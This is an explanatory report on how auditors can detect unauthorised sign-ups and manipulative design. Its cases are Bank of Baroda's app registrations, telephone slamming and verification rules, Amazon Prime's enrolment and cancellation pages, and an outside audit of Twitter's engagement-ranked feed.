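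Sending auditors from another branch prevents people from checking their own work, but it doesn't make the auditors independent. Their branches had been chasing registrations too, so they could soon face any harsh standard they set. They also worked for the same managers who wanted good results. Using branch staff was practical because they know the forms and systems, and few outside firms could check 422,000 accounts within weeks. The bank could still have tested their work by having outsiders visit a random sample of the customers whose accounts the auditors had approved.

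### Consent collected after the fact

Reconfirmation, which Wells Fargo adopted after its own scandal, is useful only if the customer can safely answer no. Employees said that during the visits to Bank of Baroda customers, the staff who had made the registrations asked for a signature, threatened people who might refuse and kept only the papers on which customers had said yes.

An invented example shows how much this damages the evidence. Suppose half of the suspect customers really asked for the app. Before staff start collecting missing forms, 95% of these customers have a form on file, as do 5% of the others, whose forms staff forged at the time. An auditor who finds a form can be 95% confident that the request was genuine. Staff then obtain forms for most of the remaining customers, so that 90% of those who never asked for the app have one. If the share of genuine customers with a form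 stays at 95%, finding a form now means only a 51% chance that the request was genuine, compared with 50% before checking for a form.

The drive therefore adds some false papers and makes the genuine ones useless, unless the auditor can tell which forms existed earlier. The auditor should copy and seal the files before branches learn which accounts are under review. Forensic accountants told The Reporters' Collective that the last-minute collection of signatures amounted to forgery.

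A bank may have a good reason to ask for consent late. If a customer wants to keep using the app and the bank has no consent form, the customer can sign one with that day's date. This permits future use and leaves the original registration recorded as unauthorised. If staff backdate the form, they hide the fact that the original registration was unauthorised.

The bank needed to send an auditor with no stake in the branch's figures to find out what customers had wanted. A phone call might have reached the employee who had registered the customer, a weakness shared by Wells Fargo's confirmation emails. Visiting a sample of customers in person would have been slower, but the auditor could have asked them privately whether they had requested the app and whether they recognised the phone number on their account.

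### Counting accounts per phone number

The bank already had better evidence than the forms. According to internal emails that Gairola obtained, about 62,000 accounts in the Bhopal zone were linked to about 1,300 phone numbers in 2022. That is an average of nearly 48 accounts per number, and many numbers had more than 100. The zone had been celebrated within the bank for its bob World registrations.

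A computer can find this pattern by flagging phone numbers linked to more than a set number of accounts. The limit should be above one, because families share phones. With a limit of eight, the 1,300 numbers in Bhopal could carry at most 10,400 accounts, so at least 51,600 of the 62,000 accounts would be over the limit. An auditor should examine every account on a flagged number, since the rule cannot identify which accounts, if any, belong there.

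This test works well because the fraud required staff to reuse phones. They had to receive a passcode for each customer they registered, and they had far fewer phones than customers. The records also cover every account and sit in the bank's central systems, so a branch cannot fix them by collecting signatures in a village. Checking forms, by contrast, takes weeks and depends on the forms the branch hands over.

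But staff who know the limit can stay below it by buying SIM cards or borrowing more relatives' phones. The rule also fails to flag a family of five whom staff registered on one shared number without asking four of them. A bank can also delete bogus links from its records. In emails, the bank acknowledged the risk of fraud and told branches to inquire discreetly into which numbers to unlink. According to The Reporters' Collective, management was removing bogus links while branches were still adding new ones. An auditor therefore needs the history of every link, including deleted ones.

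Some of the shared numbers may also have nothing to do with the app. One whistleblower said staff commonly entered their own number when they opened an account for someone without a phone. That is still a security risk, but it was not necessarily a response to the sign-up target. The app's log could distinguish the two cases. If someone used one number to register an account, deregister it and register another within minutes, and did so dozens of times, the target is by far the most likely reason.

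### The bank's denials and the regulator's ban

Before the first article appeared, Bank of Baroda told the journalists that it had "a robust system with the necessary controls in place". It said customers had to visit a branch in person and pass a two-factor check to register or change a phone number. The employees' complaint was that branches had not followed this official procedure. Gairola wrote that the bank did not dispute any of the evidence he put to it.

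On 10 October 2023, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) stopped Bank of Baroda from adding customers to its bob World app. The RBI's *Action against Bank of Baroda under section 35A* (2023) cited "material supervisory concerns" about how the bank had brought customers onto the app, but did not describe them. Existing users could keep using it. The same day, the bank assured customers in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30(LODR)* (2023) that the app was "fully secure", but also promised to "plug any remaining gaps identified". Within about a week, the bank had suspended more than 60 employees, according to a Moneycontrol report cited in Business Today's *BoB World app case* (2023).

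At a press conference on 4 November, the chief executive, Debadatta Chand, said there was "no manipulation per se", but conceded that branches had not followed some procedures and that there were gaps in documents, data errors and "wrong data feeding" (transcript in Bank of Baroda, 2023). He said the cases involved a very small percentage of customers and declined to give figures while the bank was dealing with the regulator. The bank had ended the contract of its chief digital officer, which Chand described as part of a wider action against staff in branches and at head office.

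Data errors are a weak explanation for what the emails and audit reports show. Careless typing would link accounts to many different strangers' phone numbers, rather than dozens of accounts to one employee's. Chand also said that the problem concerned "deactivated users", which fits the whistleblowers' account rather well, since registering customers and promptly deregistering them would produce such users. Neither the documents nor his admission establishes that senior executives ordered any of this.

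The RBI lifted the ban on 8 May 2024, after nearly seven months, according to Bank of Baroda's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 (LODR)* (2024). The RBI's original order had required the bank to correct the deficiencies and strengthen its registration process first, so the regulator was presumably satisfied that it had done both. The bank did not tell investors in its notice what it had changed.

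## Telephone and health-plan switching: checking each sale with the customer

American telephone rules require a company to have evidence that a customer agreed before it takes over their traditional landline service. The company can get this evidence through third-party verification, a recorded conversation between the customer and an independent verifier. Honest companies have used this method for decades, but dishonest ones found several ways around it. Bank of Baroda, by contrast, looked for proof of consent long after its staff had registered customers, and Wells Fargo sends its confirmation emails after an account is open.

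### Why companies switched people without asking

Slamming means changing someone's telephone company without their permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, says it began in the 1980s, after the break-up of AT&T opened long-distance calling to competition (*Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges*, 2025). The long-distance company that stood to gain the customer sent a change request to the customer's local telephone company, which made the switch.

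Each switch brought in revenue from the next bill, so the company had a motive even if it paid its sellers no commission. A commission for each switch would give the seller the same motive. Some slams were computer or clerical errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Slamming*, a 2006 report for Congress, notes that victims often found out only when an unfamiliar name appeared on their bill, and that those who did not read their bills could go months without noticing.

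Since November 2000, a company caught slamming has had to pay the customer's chosen company 150% of what it collected from the customer. The chosen company keeps 100% and passes the other 50% to the customer. Customers who have not yet paid owe nothing for the first 30 days after the switch.

This is a weak deterrent if few victims complain. Suppose a company slams 100 people and collects $40 from each, or $4,000 in all. If 20 of them complain successfully, the company pays out $60 for each, or $1,200, and keeps $2,800 before its own costs. It breaks even only if two-thirds of its victims complain successfully. Fines can change that calculation, but only if the FCC collects them. In 1998 it imposed penalties of $5.7 million on the Fletcher Companies, which had drawn more than 1,400 complaints. The group had stopped providing service the year before, and the FCC revoked its operating authority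 to keep it from starting again. By 2006 the FCC had not collected the money.

### The verification call

The FCC's *Implementation of the Subscriber Carrier Selection Changes Provisions of the Telecommunications Act* (2026) sets out what the rules require. Companies can also use a signed form, known as a letter of agency, or have the customer call a dedicated toll-free number. A third-party check after a sales call goes roughly as follows:

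1. The seller connects the customer to an "appropriately qualified independent third party". About ten firms do this work.
2. The seller leaves the call.
3. The verifier establishes who the customer is and takes a detail such as a date of birth. The customer must confirm that they have authority over the line, want to change company and understand that this is what they are agreeing to.
4. The verifier also covers the companies' names (except the one losing the customer), the telephone numbers and the types of service involved.
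5. The new company sends in the change request and keeps the record of the check for at least two years.

The verifier must speak the same language that was used in the sales call and may not promote the new company's services. Since 2008 the verifier has also had to say explicitly that the customer is authorising a change of company. The FCC added this requirement after finding that companies used ambiguous wording, which could leave customers thinking they had agreed to an upgrade or a combined bill.

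The seller has to leave the call, presumably so that the customer can answer without prompting or pressure. But a company can exempt itself for two years at a time by certifying that its sales agents cannot leave the call. The FCC estimates that about 100 companies use this exemption. The exemption seems generous, given how much the check depends on the seller's absence.

The rules also stop the local telephone company from asking the customer whether the request is genuine, unless the customer has already "frozen" their choice of company. The FCC originally worried that the local company might delay the switch or use the call to win the customer back. Although the local company knows the customer and did not make the sale, it has its own reason to want a "no" if it is about to lose business.

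Even a properly conducted check may record the consent of the wrong person. The FCC once fined AT&T $80,000 over switches that someone other than the subscriber had approved, although AT&T had followed the verification procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court threw out the fines in 2003. The court held that the law required companies to verify a switch, but not to guarantee that the person who answered the telephone had authority to approve it.

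### How sellers defeated the check

The simplest method was to deceive the customer before the verifier joined the call. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2017) describes several cases. In one, a caller from Advantage Telecommunications told a woman that Advantage was taking over her existing company's long-distance service, and coached her to say "yes" to all the verifier's questions. She would have seemed to the verifier to understand and agree.

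Preferred Long Distance's telemarketers falsely claimed a connection with AT&T. One customer reported that the seller told her the verifier would call Preferred a separate company, but that this was only a technicality the FCC required. This made the verifier's accurate disclosure seem to confirm what the seller had said.

Other sellers obtained recordings without real verification. In a case against OneLink Communications and two other companies, the FCC alleged that callers pretended to be calling about a package delivery and recorded people's answers. The companies then apparently edited these answers into fake verification calls. One person, told that the post office was holding a package, gave a false date of birth, which later appeared in the recording that supposedly proved consent. This is unusually good evidence of fabrication, because the customer had no reason to give a verifier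 that date.

An auditor who listened only to the verification recordings would have missed most of this. Advantage's customers said the recordings contained none of the false statements from the sales calls. Checking that the verifier asked every required question would not have helped either, since a well-coached customer answers them all correctly.

### The 2018 changes

In 2018 the FCC extended its rules to the sales call itself. A material misrepresentation in that call invalidates the customer's consent, even if the verification that followed looks perfect (Federal Register, 2018). The customer does not have to prove that the seller lied deliberately. Once a customer makes a credible allegation, the company must rebut it with persuasive evidence (FCC, *Small Entity Compliance Guide*, 2019).

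The FCC considered making companies record the whole sales call but decided against it because of the cost of equipment and storage, given that the vast majority of calls lead to no complaint. Companies may still choose to record, and the shifted burden of proof gives honest ones a reason to do so. This is a sensible compromise for customers who complain, but it does little for those who never discover the deception, because companies don't have to keep recordings that an auditor could sample.

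A company that the FCC fines for abusing third-party verification is now also barred from using it for five years and must rely on another accepted method, such as a letter of agency. The penalty makes selling by telephone less convenient, but it may also lead a dishonest seller to replace recorded conversations with signatures, which are barely harder to fake.

In the same year, the FCC stopped requiring verifiers to ask customers to approve each type of service separately, for instance two categories of long-distance call that existed mainly in regulation. It saw little benefit in asking people to choose between categories that might be "outdated and unfamiliar to them". More questions do not necessarily produce better consent, particularly if customers learn to say "yes" until the call ends.

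### What happened to complaints

The FCC received far fewer slamming complaints after the 1990s:

| Period | Complaints to the FCC |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 8,761 |
| 1996 | 12,795 |
| 1997 | 20,475 |
| 1998 | 20,154 |
| 2005 | 1,932 |
| 2015 and 2016 together | Almost 8,000, including "cramming" (unauthorised charges on a telephone bill) |
| 2025, to late July | None that described a slam |

Slamming complaints to the FCC fell by about 90% between 1998 and 2005, and stricter verification rules took effect in April 1999. But the FCC also began letting states handle complaints, and 37 had chosen to do so by 2006, so some complaints went to the states instead. Penalties for slamming had increased as well, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the verification call.

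The 2015–16 figure is also too low, as the FCC acknowledged. Some victims never noticed, and others may have been among the 50,000 or so people who complained about "billing". The 2015–16 figure can't be compared with the earlier ones because it also counts cramming and covers two years.

We also can't learn much about the 2018 changes from the recent absence of complaints. The FCC was already citing a decline in complaints when it adopted the changes. Most Americans have since moved to mobile or internet telephone services, and few still buy local and long-distance service separately.

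The verification rules do not cover switches to mobile or internet services, so the FCC does not count an unauthorised switch to one of them as slamming. The FCC says that most people who alleged slamming in recent years were describing such switches, involving two providers. One was Telplex Communications, formerly Preferred Long Distance, whose sellers had claimed a connection with AT&T. In 2021 the FCC denied a complaint about misleading sales calls by Telplex because the service ran over the internet, though the harm to that customer may have been much the same as to earlier ones.

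### Switching health plans

Some insurance agents similarly switched people's health plans without their consent on the federal health-insurance marketplace, where Americans without employer or government coverage can buy a plan. An unwanted plan can do more harm than an unwanted telephone company, for example if it does not cover the patient's usual doctor.

In 2024 the federal government restricted plan changes by agents who were not already linked to a customer's enrolment. Such an agent had to join a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call centre, or have the customer confirm the change directly.

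The call centre is a better verifier than a firm working for the seller because it gains nothing from the switch. But the agent is on the call and can prompt the customer, which the telephone rules try to prevent. Direct confirmation keeps the agent out only if the customer controls the account used to confirm. Bank of Baroda's passcodes failed when staff had chosen the phone that received them, and an agent who set up a customer's online account could exploit the same weakness.

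Regulators should also be careful about treating a fall in switches through agents as success. It could reflect less fraud, or it could reflect inconvenience, because an extra call will put off some people who wanted to change plans. Interviewing a random sample of people who switched, and some who gave up, would help to separate the two.

### What the check costs and who pays

Verifiers handle about a million telephone switches a year at an average cost of $2.63 each, according to the FCC. If each slam costs a customer $50 in charges and trouble (an invented figure), the check pays for itself when it prevents about one slam in every 19 switches. One in 19 would be a very high rate of fraud for an ordinary market, though perhaps not for the worst telemarketers. Complaint counts cannot show whether the check prevents that many slams, because they don't include the ones it deterred.

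The call also takes time from customers who have already decided to switch. The FCC now thinks its rules may be making legitimate switches "cumbersome and annoying", and in July 2025 it proposed removing the detailed requirements for third-party verification. Companies would design their own reasonable procedures. If a customer disputed a switch, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it had followed its procedures and had not misled the customer. The FCC asked whether slamming might return under the simpler rule. Six months later, it was still seeking to renew the paperwork requirements for the existing rule.

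The case for simplifying is fairly strong for landlines, where the old form of slamming has almost died out, but it is weaker for sales in general. Customers who have not noticed a switch will not dispute it, and without an outside verifier, the seller may be the only party that ever asked them whether they agreed to it.

Outside verifiers have a conflict of interest because the company making the sale hires them. Paying them for each call, whatever the customer answers, removes the most obvious incentive to approve doubtful sales. But a verifier that rejects many sales may still worry about losing the contract to a more lenient competitor. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers itself, or by checking a random sample of approved sales and publishing each verifier's error rate.

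### Authorised sales and suitable sales

A customer can authorise the sale of a product that does not suit them. Authorisation means that the right person knowingly agreed, while suitability depends on the customer's needs and on what else they could have bought. The questions a verifier must ask are almost entirely about authorisation, and do not cover how many long-distance calls the customer makes or whether the new company will charge more for them.

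The FCC describes how Central Telecom billed a woman for long-distance service she did not use, including for several months after she died. Even if she had agreed to the service on a recorded line, she would have been paying for something she did not use. The Indian widow who signed for a life policy she could not afford had the same problem, but a much larger one.

The call also gives an uncertain customer little help. If the customer has more questions for the seller, the verifier must warn the customer that completing the check will authorise the switch. The verifier may not give further information that promotes the service. This keeps the verifier from becoming a second salesperson, but it leaves only the seller, who wants the sale, to explain the product.

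An auditor would need different evidence to judge whether a sale suited the customer. For telephone service, the auditor could take a random sample of verified switches and compare what customers paid before and afterwards for similar use. Some people will have paid more for better service, so the auditor would also have to ask why they switched. Mystery shoppers could also pose as people who make no long-distance calls and record whether the seller tries to sign them up anyway.

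## Amazon Prime: sign-up and cancellation design

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes fast delivery and streaming video, and costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. Most new members start with a free trial that Amazon offers while they are buying something else, so Amazon sells Prime through the design of a few checkout pages rather than through salespeople. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had used dark patterns to enrol millions of people without their consent and had made it hard for them to leave.

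Amazon settled the FTC's case for $2.5 billion in September 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to CBS News' *Amazon customers can now file a refund claim*. The settlement came on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Most of the detail about Amazon's internal discussions comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). The complaint quotes emails and memos that the FTC selected to support its case, and the public version blacks out most of the test figures.

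### The sign-up pages

Before October 2022, a new customer who bought something on Amazon typically went through four pages:

1. The delivery page offered free same-day delivery "with a free trial of Amazon Prime", without giving Prime's price. The FTC says Amazon selected this option in advance.
2. The payment page took the customer's card details and did not mention Prime.
3. The "Universal Prime Decision Page", or a close variant, made the customer accept or refuse Prime before going on.
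4. The final page offered Prime again to anyone who had refused, with the words "No commitment. Cancel anytime."

The complaint treats choosing Prime delivery on the first page as joining Prime, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) says this choice only led to the decision page.

The decision page is the most contested. In May 2018 its large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, which turned into a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To refuse, the customer had to click a blue text link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom, often off-screen on a phone. Customers who clicked the orange button and then abandoned their purchase still became members.

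### Cancelling through "Iliad"

Amazon launched its online cancellation process in 2016 and called it Iliad internally. On a computer it worked as follows:

1. On the Prime account page, the member opened a menu and clicked "End Membership". This did not end the membership, but opened Iliad.
2. The first screen showed how the member had used Prime, with links to deals, videos and music. Of its three main buttons, one kept the membership, one set a reminder and one led to the next screen.
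3. The second screen offered annual payment and discounts for students and people on government assistance, followed by the same three choices.
4. The third screen offered a reminder, keeping the membership, pausing it, ending it on the renewal date or ending it immediately.

The FTC counted at least six clicks to cancel on a computer and eight on a phone, compared with one or two to join. It also stressed that only one of the last five options cancelled the membership immediately. This second criticism is slightly unfair, since ending the membership on the renewal date also stopped future charges.

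The wording of the first screen looks worse, because for years the button to continue had labels such as "Cancel My Benefits" although two more screens followed. An internal working group found in 2020 that some customers left early because they thought they had finished cancelling. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers did not get the new label until October 2022.

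The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, by how many cancellations it prevented. That number combines members who stayed because they liked the annual discount with members who gave up or wrongly believed they had cancelled. Members' later behaviour helps to separate these groups. The court cited evidence that many members who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime benefits for the following 90 days.

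### What staff knew about accidental sign-ups

Amazon measured unintended sign-ups in several ways. Its survey of people who cancelled included the answer "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". It studied how many monthly charges people had paid before they called to complain. In September 2020 it also estimated how many subscribers were "unaware" that they had joined. All the results are redacted in the complaint, but the issue was called "well documented" in a staff newsletter and "an unspoken cancer" in another document that the court quotes.

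Each measure has a weakness, so an auditor would want to see several of them move together. Surveys of people who cancel miss those who have not noticed the charge, which is easy to overlook among other Amazon purchases. Some people who forgot to cancel a trial may also say they joined by accident.

Amazon judged the Prime department mainly by its number of subscribers, and a separate group, Shopping Design, partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. Shopping Design was therefore responsible for the counter-metric but had no authority to change the Prime pages. When designers asked Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime from 2018 to 2021, about dark patterns, he allegedly replied that people who joined unknowingly would discover a great programme and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with the situation.

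### Clearer pages and lost subscriptions

Staff pressed for clearer pages in four successive years. The FTC's account of what happened is:

| Year | Clearer design | Effect on sign-ups | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Test on a small share of US customers: "Start your 30-day FREE trial" button, plain "No Thanks" link, price outside the small print | Fell | Prime department ended the project |
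| 2019 | Executives discussed making Prime as easy to refuse as to join | Memo predicted a short-term fall | Improvements allowed only "while not hurting signups" |
| 2020 | US launch in September: "No thanks" button, visible price, "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the sign-up button | Fell, putting financial goals out of reach | Reversed after a review in December |
| 2021 | Memo on clearer sign-up and easier cancellation | Memo warned of a "shock to business performance" | No change at first; some changes agreed around May, after the FTC had demanded records |

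The complaint says subscriptions fell each time Amazon made sign-up clearer, but the only actual page changes it describes are from 2018 and 2020.

According to an internal memo from 2020, clearer pages would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members", which made them "a bad guy" for the membership total that the department wanted to increase. Managers therefore repeatedly prioritised other projects. Another memo that year called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments used the existing, confusing page as the baseline. Each accidental sign-up that a clearer page prevented therefore counted as a loss.

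### The test archive as audit evidence

Because A/B tests assign shoppers to pages at random, a large difference in sign-ups almost certainly comes from the design. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm shows its old page to 100,000 shoppers and a clearer one to another 100,000. The old page produces 5,000 sign-ups and the clearer page 4,200. If all 800 lost members would have paid $14.99 a month, the clearer page costs the firm about $12,000 a month in revenue. If executives see this result and keep the old page, an auditor has a record that they knew the clearer page reduced sign-ups and chose not to give up the revenue.

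The 800 are not all accidental members, because some people who see the price more clearly will turn down a trial they would have enjoyed. The auditor can learn more by checking how many people in each group use Prime. If 700 of the 5,000 never use it, compared with 100 of the 4,200, the old page has added 600 unused memberships and 200 used ones. Some of the 600 will have joined deliberately and forgotten, so 600 isn't a count of people who were tricked. The auditor also can't use an archive to find a harm that the firm never measured.

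Getting the records may be the hardest part. The FTC first demanded them in March 2021. It alleges that Amazon proposed searching the files of only eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant material, and produced fewer than 9,000 documents in a year. The FTC realised how much Amazon had left out when Business Insider published leaked information in March 2022. Staff also allegedly marked ordinary business discussions as legally privileged. One employee wrote that "clarity is a P&C [privileged and confidential] topic".

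An auditor should ask for the full log from the testing software, including abandoned experiments, rather than rely on search terms the firm suggests. The auditor should then compare the log with the dates when the public pages changed.

### Amazon's defence and the ruling before trial

The FTC relied largely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. A seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

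Amazon argued that ROSCA did not apply to Prime and that the company had complied with it anyway. Employees testified that few customers joined unintentionally, and the executives said they worked "constantly" to improve the customer's experience. Amazon's experts testified that the designs were familiar from other websites and made a reasonable customer more likely to notice the terms. Amazon also had evidence that customers could easily find, understand and complete the Iliad cancellation process, and it pointed out that members could cancel in other ways.

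Some of Amazon's defence is persuasive, such as its argument that a shopper who sees "No Thanks" beside "Start your Prime FREE trial" will probably understand the choice. But that argument applies to the clearer wording, and is a much weaker defence of a button that offered free two-day shipping. Evidence that people can complete the Iliad cancellation process also needs careful interpretation, because people asked to cancel by a researcher may persist longer than members at home.

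On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that ROSCA covered Prime and that Amazon had broken its first requirement by taking billing details before showing customers the terms. He left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. The court never decided whether Amazon had deceived anyone.

The judge also found that Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, a vice president of Prime, had violated ROSCA, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). The judge left the liability of a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, for trial. The FTC says Grandinetti set the 2019 condition about not hurting sign-ups. But Prime did not report directly to him until 2021, according to Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*.

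### The settlement

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Two executives, Lindsay and Ghani (FTC, 2025), paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The $2.5 billion total is about a tenth of what Prime fees brought in each year, which was $25 billion according to the complaint. Whether that deters anyone depends on how much of the revenue came from people who never meant to join, a figure missing from the public complaint.

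Amazon must disclose Prime's terms clearly, obtain express informed consent and let customers cancel easily by the method they used to join. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that an independent monitor will oversee compliance. Amazon must also keep detailed records of every version of its sign-up and cancellation screens, including hidden links, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule*. Those records will help an auditor establish what customers saw, but the auditor would still need the test results to learn how each version affected sign-ups.

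Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law", according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Settles FTC Suit Alleging Prime Membership Trickery for $2.5 Billion*. It also said that the required processes largely matched those it had used for several years. Amazon had shortened Iliad in the United States in spring 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. After that change, the FTC still counted five clicks to cancel on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns To Dupe Prime Subscribers*.

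The settlement left the law on cancellation rather vague. In July 2025 a federal appeals court had struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule. Proskauer argues that this made little practical difference, because the FTC can still enforce ROSCA. But ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel without defining "simple". Judge Chun took the word to mean "readily understood or performed", and the case ended before a jury could decide whether a six-click process qualified.

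### Refund claims as reconfirmation

According to CFJC Today's *Amazon To Pay $2.5 Billion For Tricking Millions Of People* (2025), about 35 million customers were affected. That would make the average refund about $43. The first payments went out automatically by late December 2025 to people who had joined through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used Prime benefits no more than three times in any 12-month period. They received up to $51, or three to four monthly fees.

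A second group could file claims from January 2026, according to Fox News' *Amazon Prime settlement could put money back in your pocket* (Betz, 2026). These people had used fewer than ten benefits in a 12-month period and had either joined unintentionally or tried and failed to cancel online. They had to tick a box to confirm their grounds and file by 27 July.

The claim form was a late kind of reconfirmation. Its bias ran the opposite way to that of Bank of Baroda's signature drive, because customers could receive up to $51 by saying they had not meant to join. Many also had to remember a click from several years earlier. People who ignored the notice may have wanted Prime or thought the refund too small to bother with. Amazon reviewed the claims itself, which is a conflict of interest, although it had records of which pages each person had used.

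The FTC (2026) announced additional payments in September 2026. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order had raised the maximum refund to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. Geo News reports in *Amazon FTC settlement refund eligibility* (2026) that members who had used up to 20 benefits in a 12-month period now qualified, and that payments were due to continue until April 2027. The higher limit covers about 13 monthly fees, which is much fairer to people who took a year to notice the charge.

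Automatic refunds reach more of the people who were harmed, but nobody asks members whether they meant to join, so low use has to serve as the evidence that they didn't. Someone who joined on purpose but rarely ordered anything can therefore get a refund, while someone who joined by accident and often used free Prime delivery may get none.

### Counting dark patterns across many sites

Few auditors will see a company's internal tests, but anyone can examine its public pages. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used automated browsing to collect about 53,000 product pages from roughly 11,000 shopping sites. They used software to group similar text, then read through the groups and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, on about 11% of the sites.

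Human review limits false alarms, but the total is a minimum because the method relied on text. It could detect the wording "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping", but not that this link was small and blue while the button for accepting was large and orange. The software also did not sign up for a subscription and try to cancel it. A scanner built for shopping pages would also miss similar tactics in a chatbot's messages.

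An auditor can estimate how much a scanner misses by having people inspect a random sample of the sites it cleared. Suppose, hypothetically, that the scanner correctly flags 1,100 of 10,000 sites, and people then find dark patterns on 30 of 200 cleared sites. At that rate, about 1,335 of the 8,900 cleared sites have dark patterns, so the scanner has found only about 45% of the sites that have them.

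The total also depends on how the auditor classifies each design. The FTC's complaint divides Amazon's designs into six types and lists the inconspicuous link for refusing Prime under both "obstruction" and "misdirection", so a careless auditor would count it twice. Even without double counting, the total would give a misleading countdown timer the same weight as a subscription that charges someone for a year. An auditor should therefore also estimate how many customers each design affects and what it costs them.

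## Social media feeds: outside audits and audits required by EU law

A social media feed is harder to inspect than Amazon's sign-up pages, which anyone could look at and judge. Each user sees different posts, and the selection changes with every visit. Researchers have still found ways to test feeds from outside. The European Union also requires the largest platforms to hire an auditor every year, but the published reports contain little about how feeds affect users.

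### Ranking by predicted engagement

Platforms usually rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For each post, software predicts the chance that the user will take each of several actions, multiplies each chance by a weight the platform has chosen, and adds up the results. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

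Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and lingering 5:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 4% | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| An insult aimed at the user's political party | 5% | 6% | 10% | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.15 |

Even if nobody at the platform wants users to be angry, a feed can put an insult at the top, above a photo that the user is four times as likely to like. An angry reply adds as much to a post's ranking score as a grateful one.

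Engagement is evidence of a revealed preference, which is inferred from what people do. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The two often agree, but a person can spend ten minutes on a quarrel and later wish the app had never shown it to them.

### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do tasks for pay. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

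Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the top tweets from their personalised feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed, to provide a chronological feed as a baseline. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in either feed, so comparing the two helps to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow.

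Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and their opponents.

The main differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one were:

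| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
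| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. The effect on anger is moderate, and most of the other effects are small. All the effects in the table were statistically significant, and the researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

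The engagement feed made readers feel happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform would presumably keep a ranking that people enjoyed coming back to.

Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. A manager who saw only those tests would have had no reason to suspect that users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

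The sample was younger (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more Democratic than the American Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Rating about 20 tweets in a row also differs from ordinary scrolling. To check the participants' judgements of authors, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets and got similar results.

The audit captured a single moment, so it cannot establish lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others that found the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. The audit may also understate what ranking does over the years. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and people who post learn to write what it promotes, so the chronological feed is already partly shaped by the algorithm.

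### Ranking by what users say they want

If the engagement score is the problem, a platform could add a prediction of what users say they want. In the invented example, suppose surveys suggest a 60% chance that the user wants posts like the holiday photo and a 20% chance that they want posts like the insult. With a weight of 2 on this prediction, the photo scores 1.70 and the insult 1.55, so the photo now ranks above the insult.

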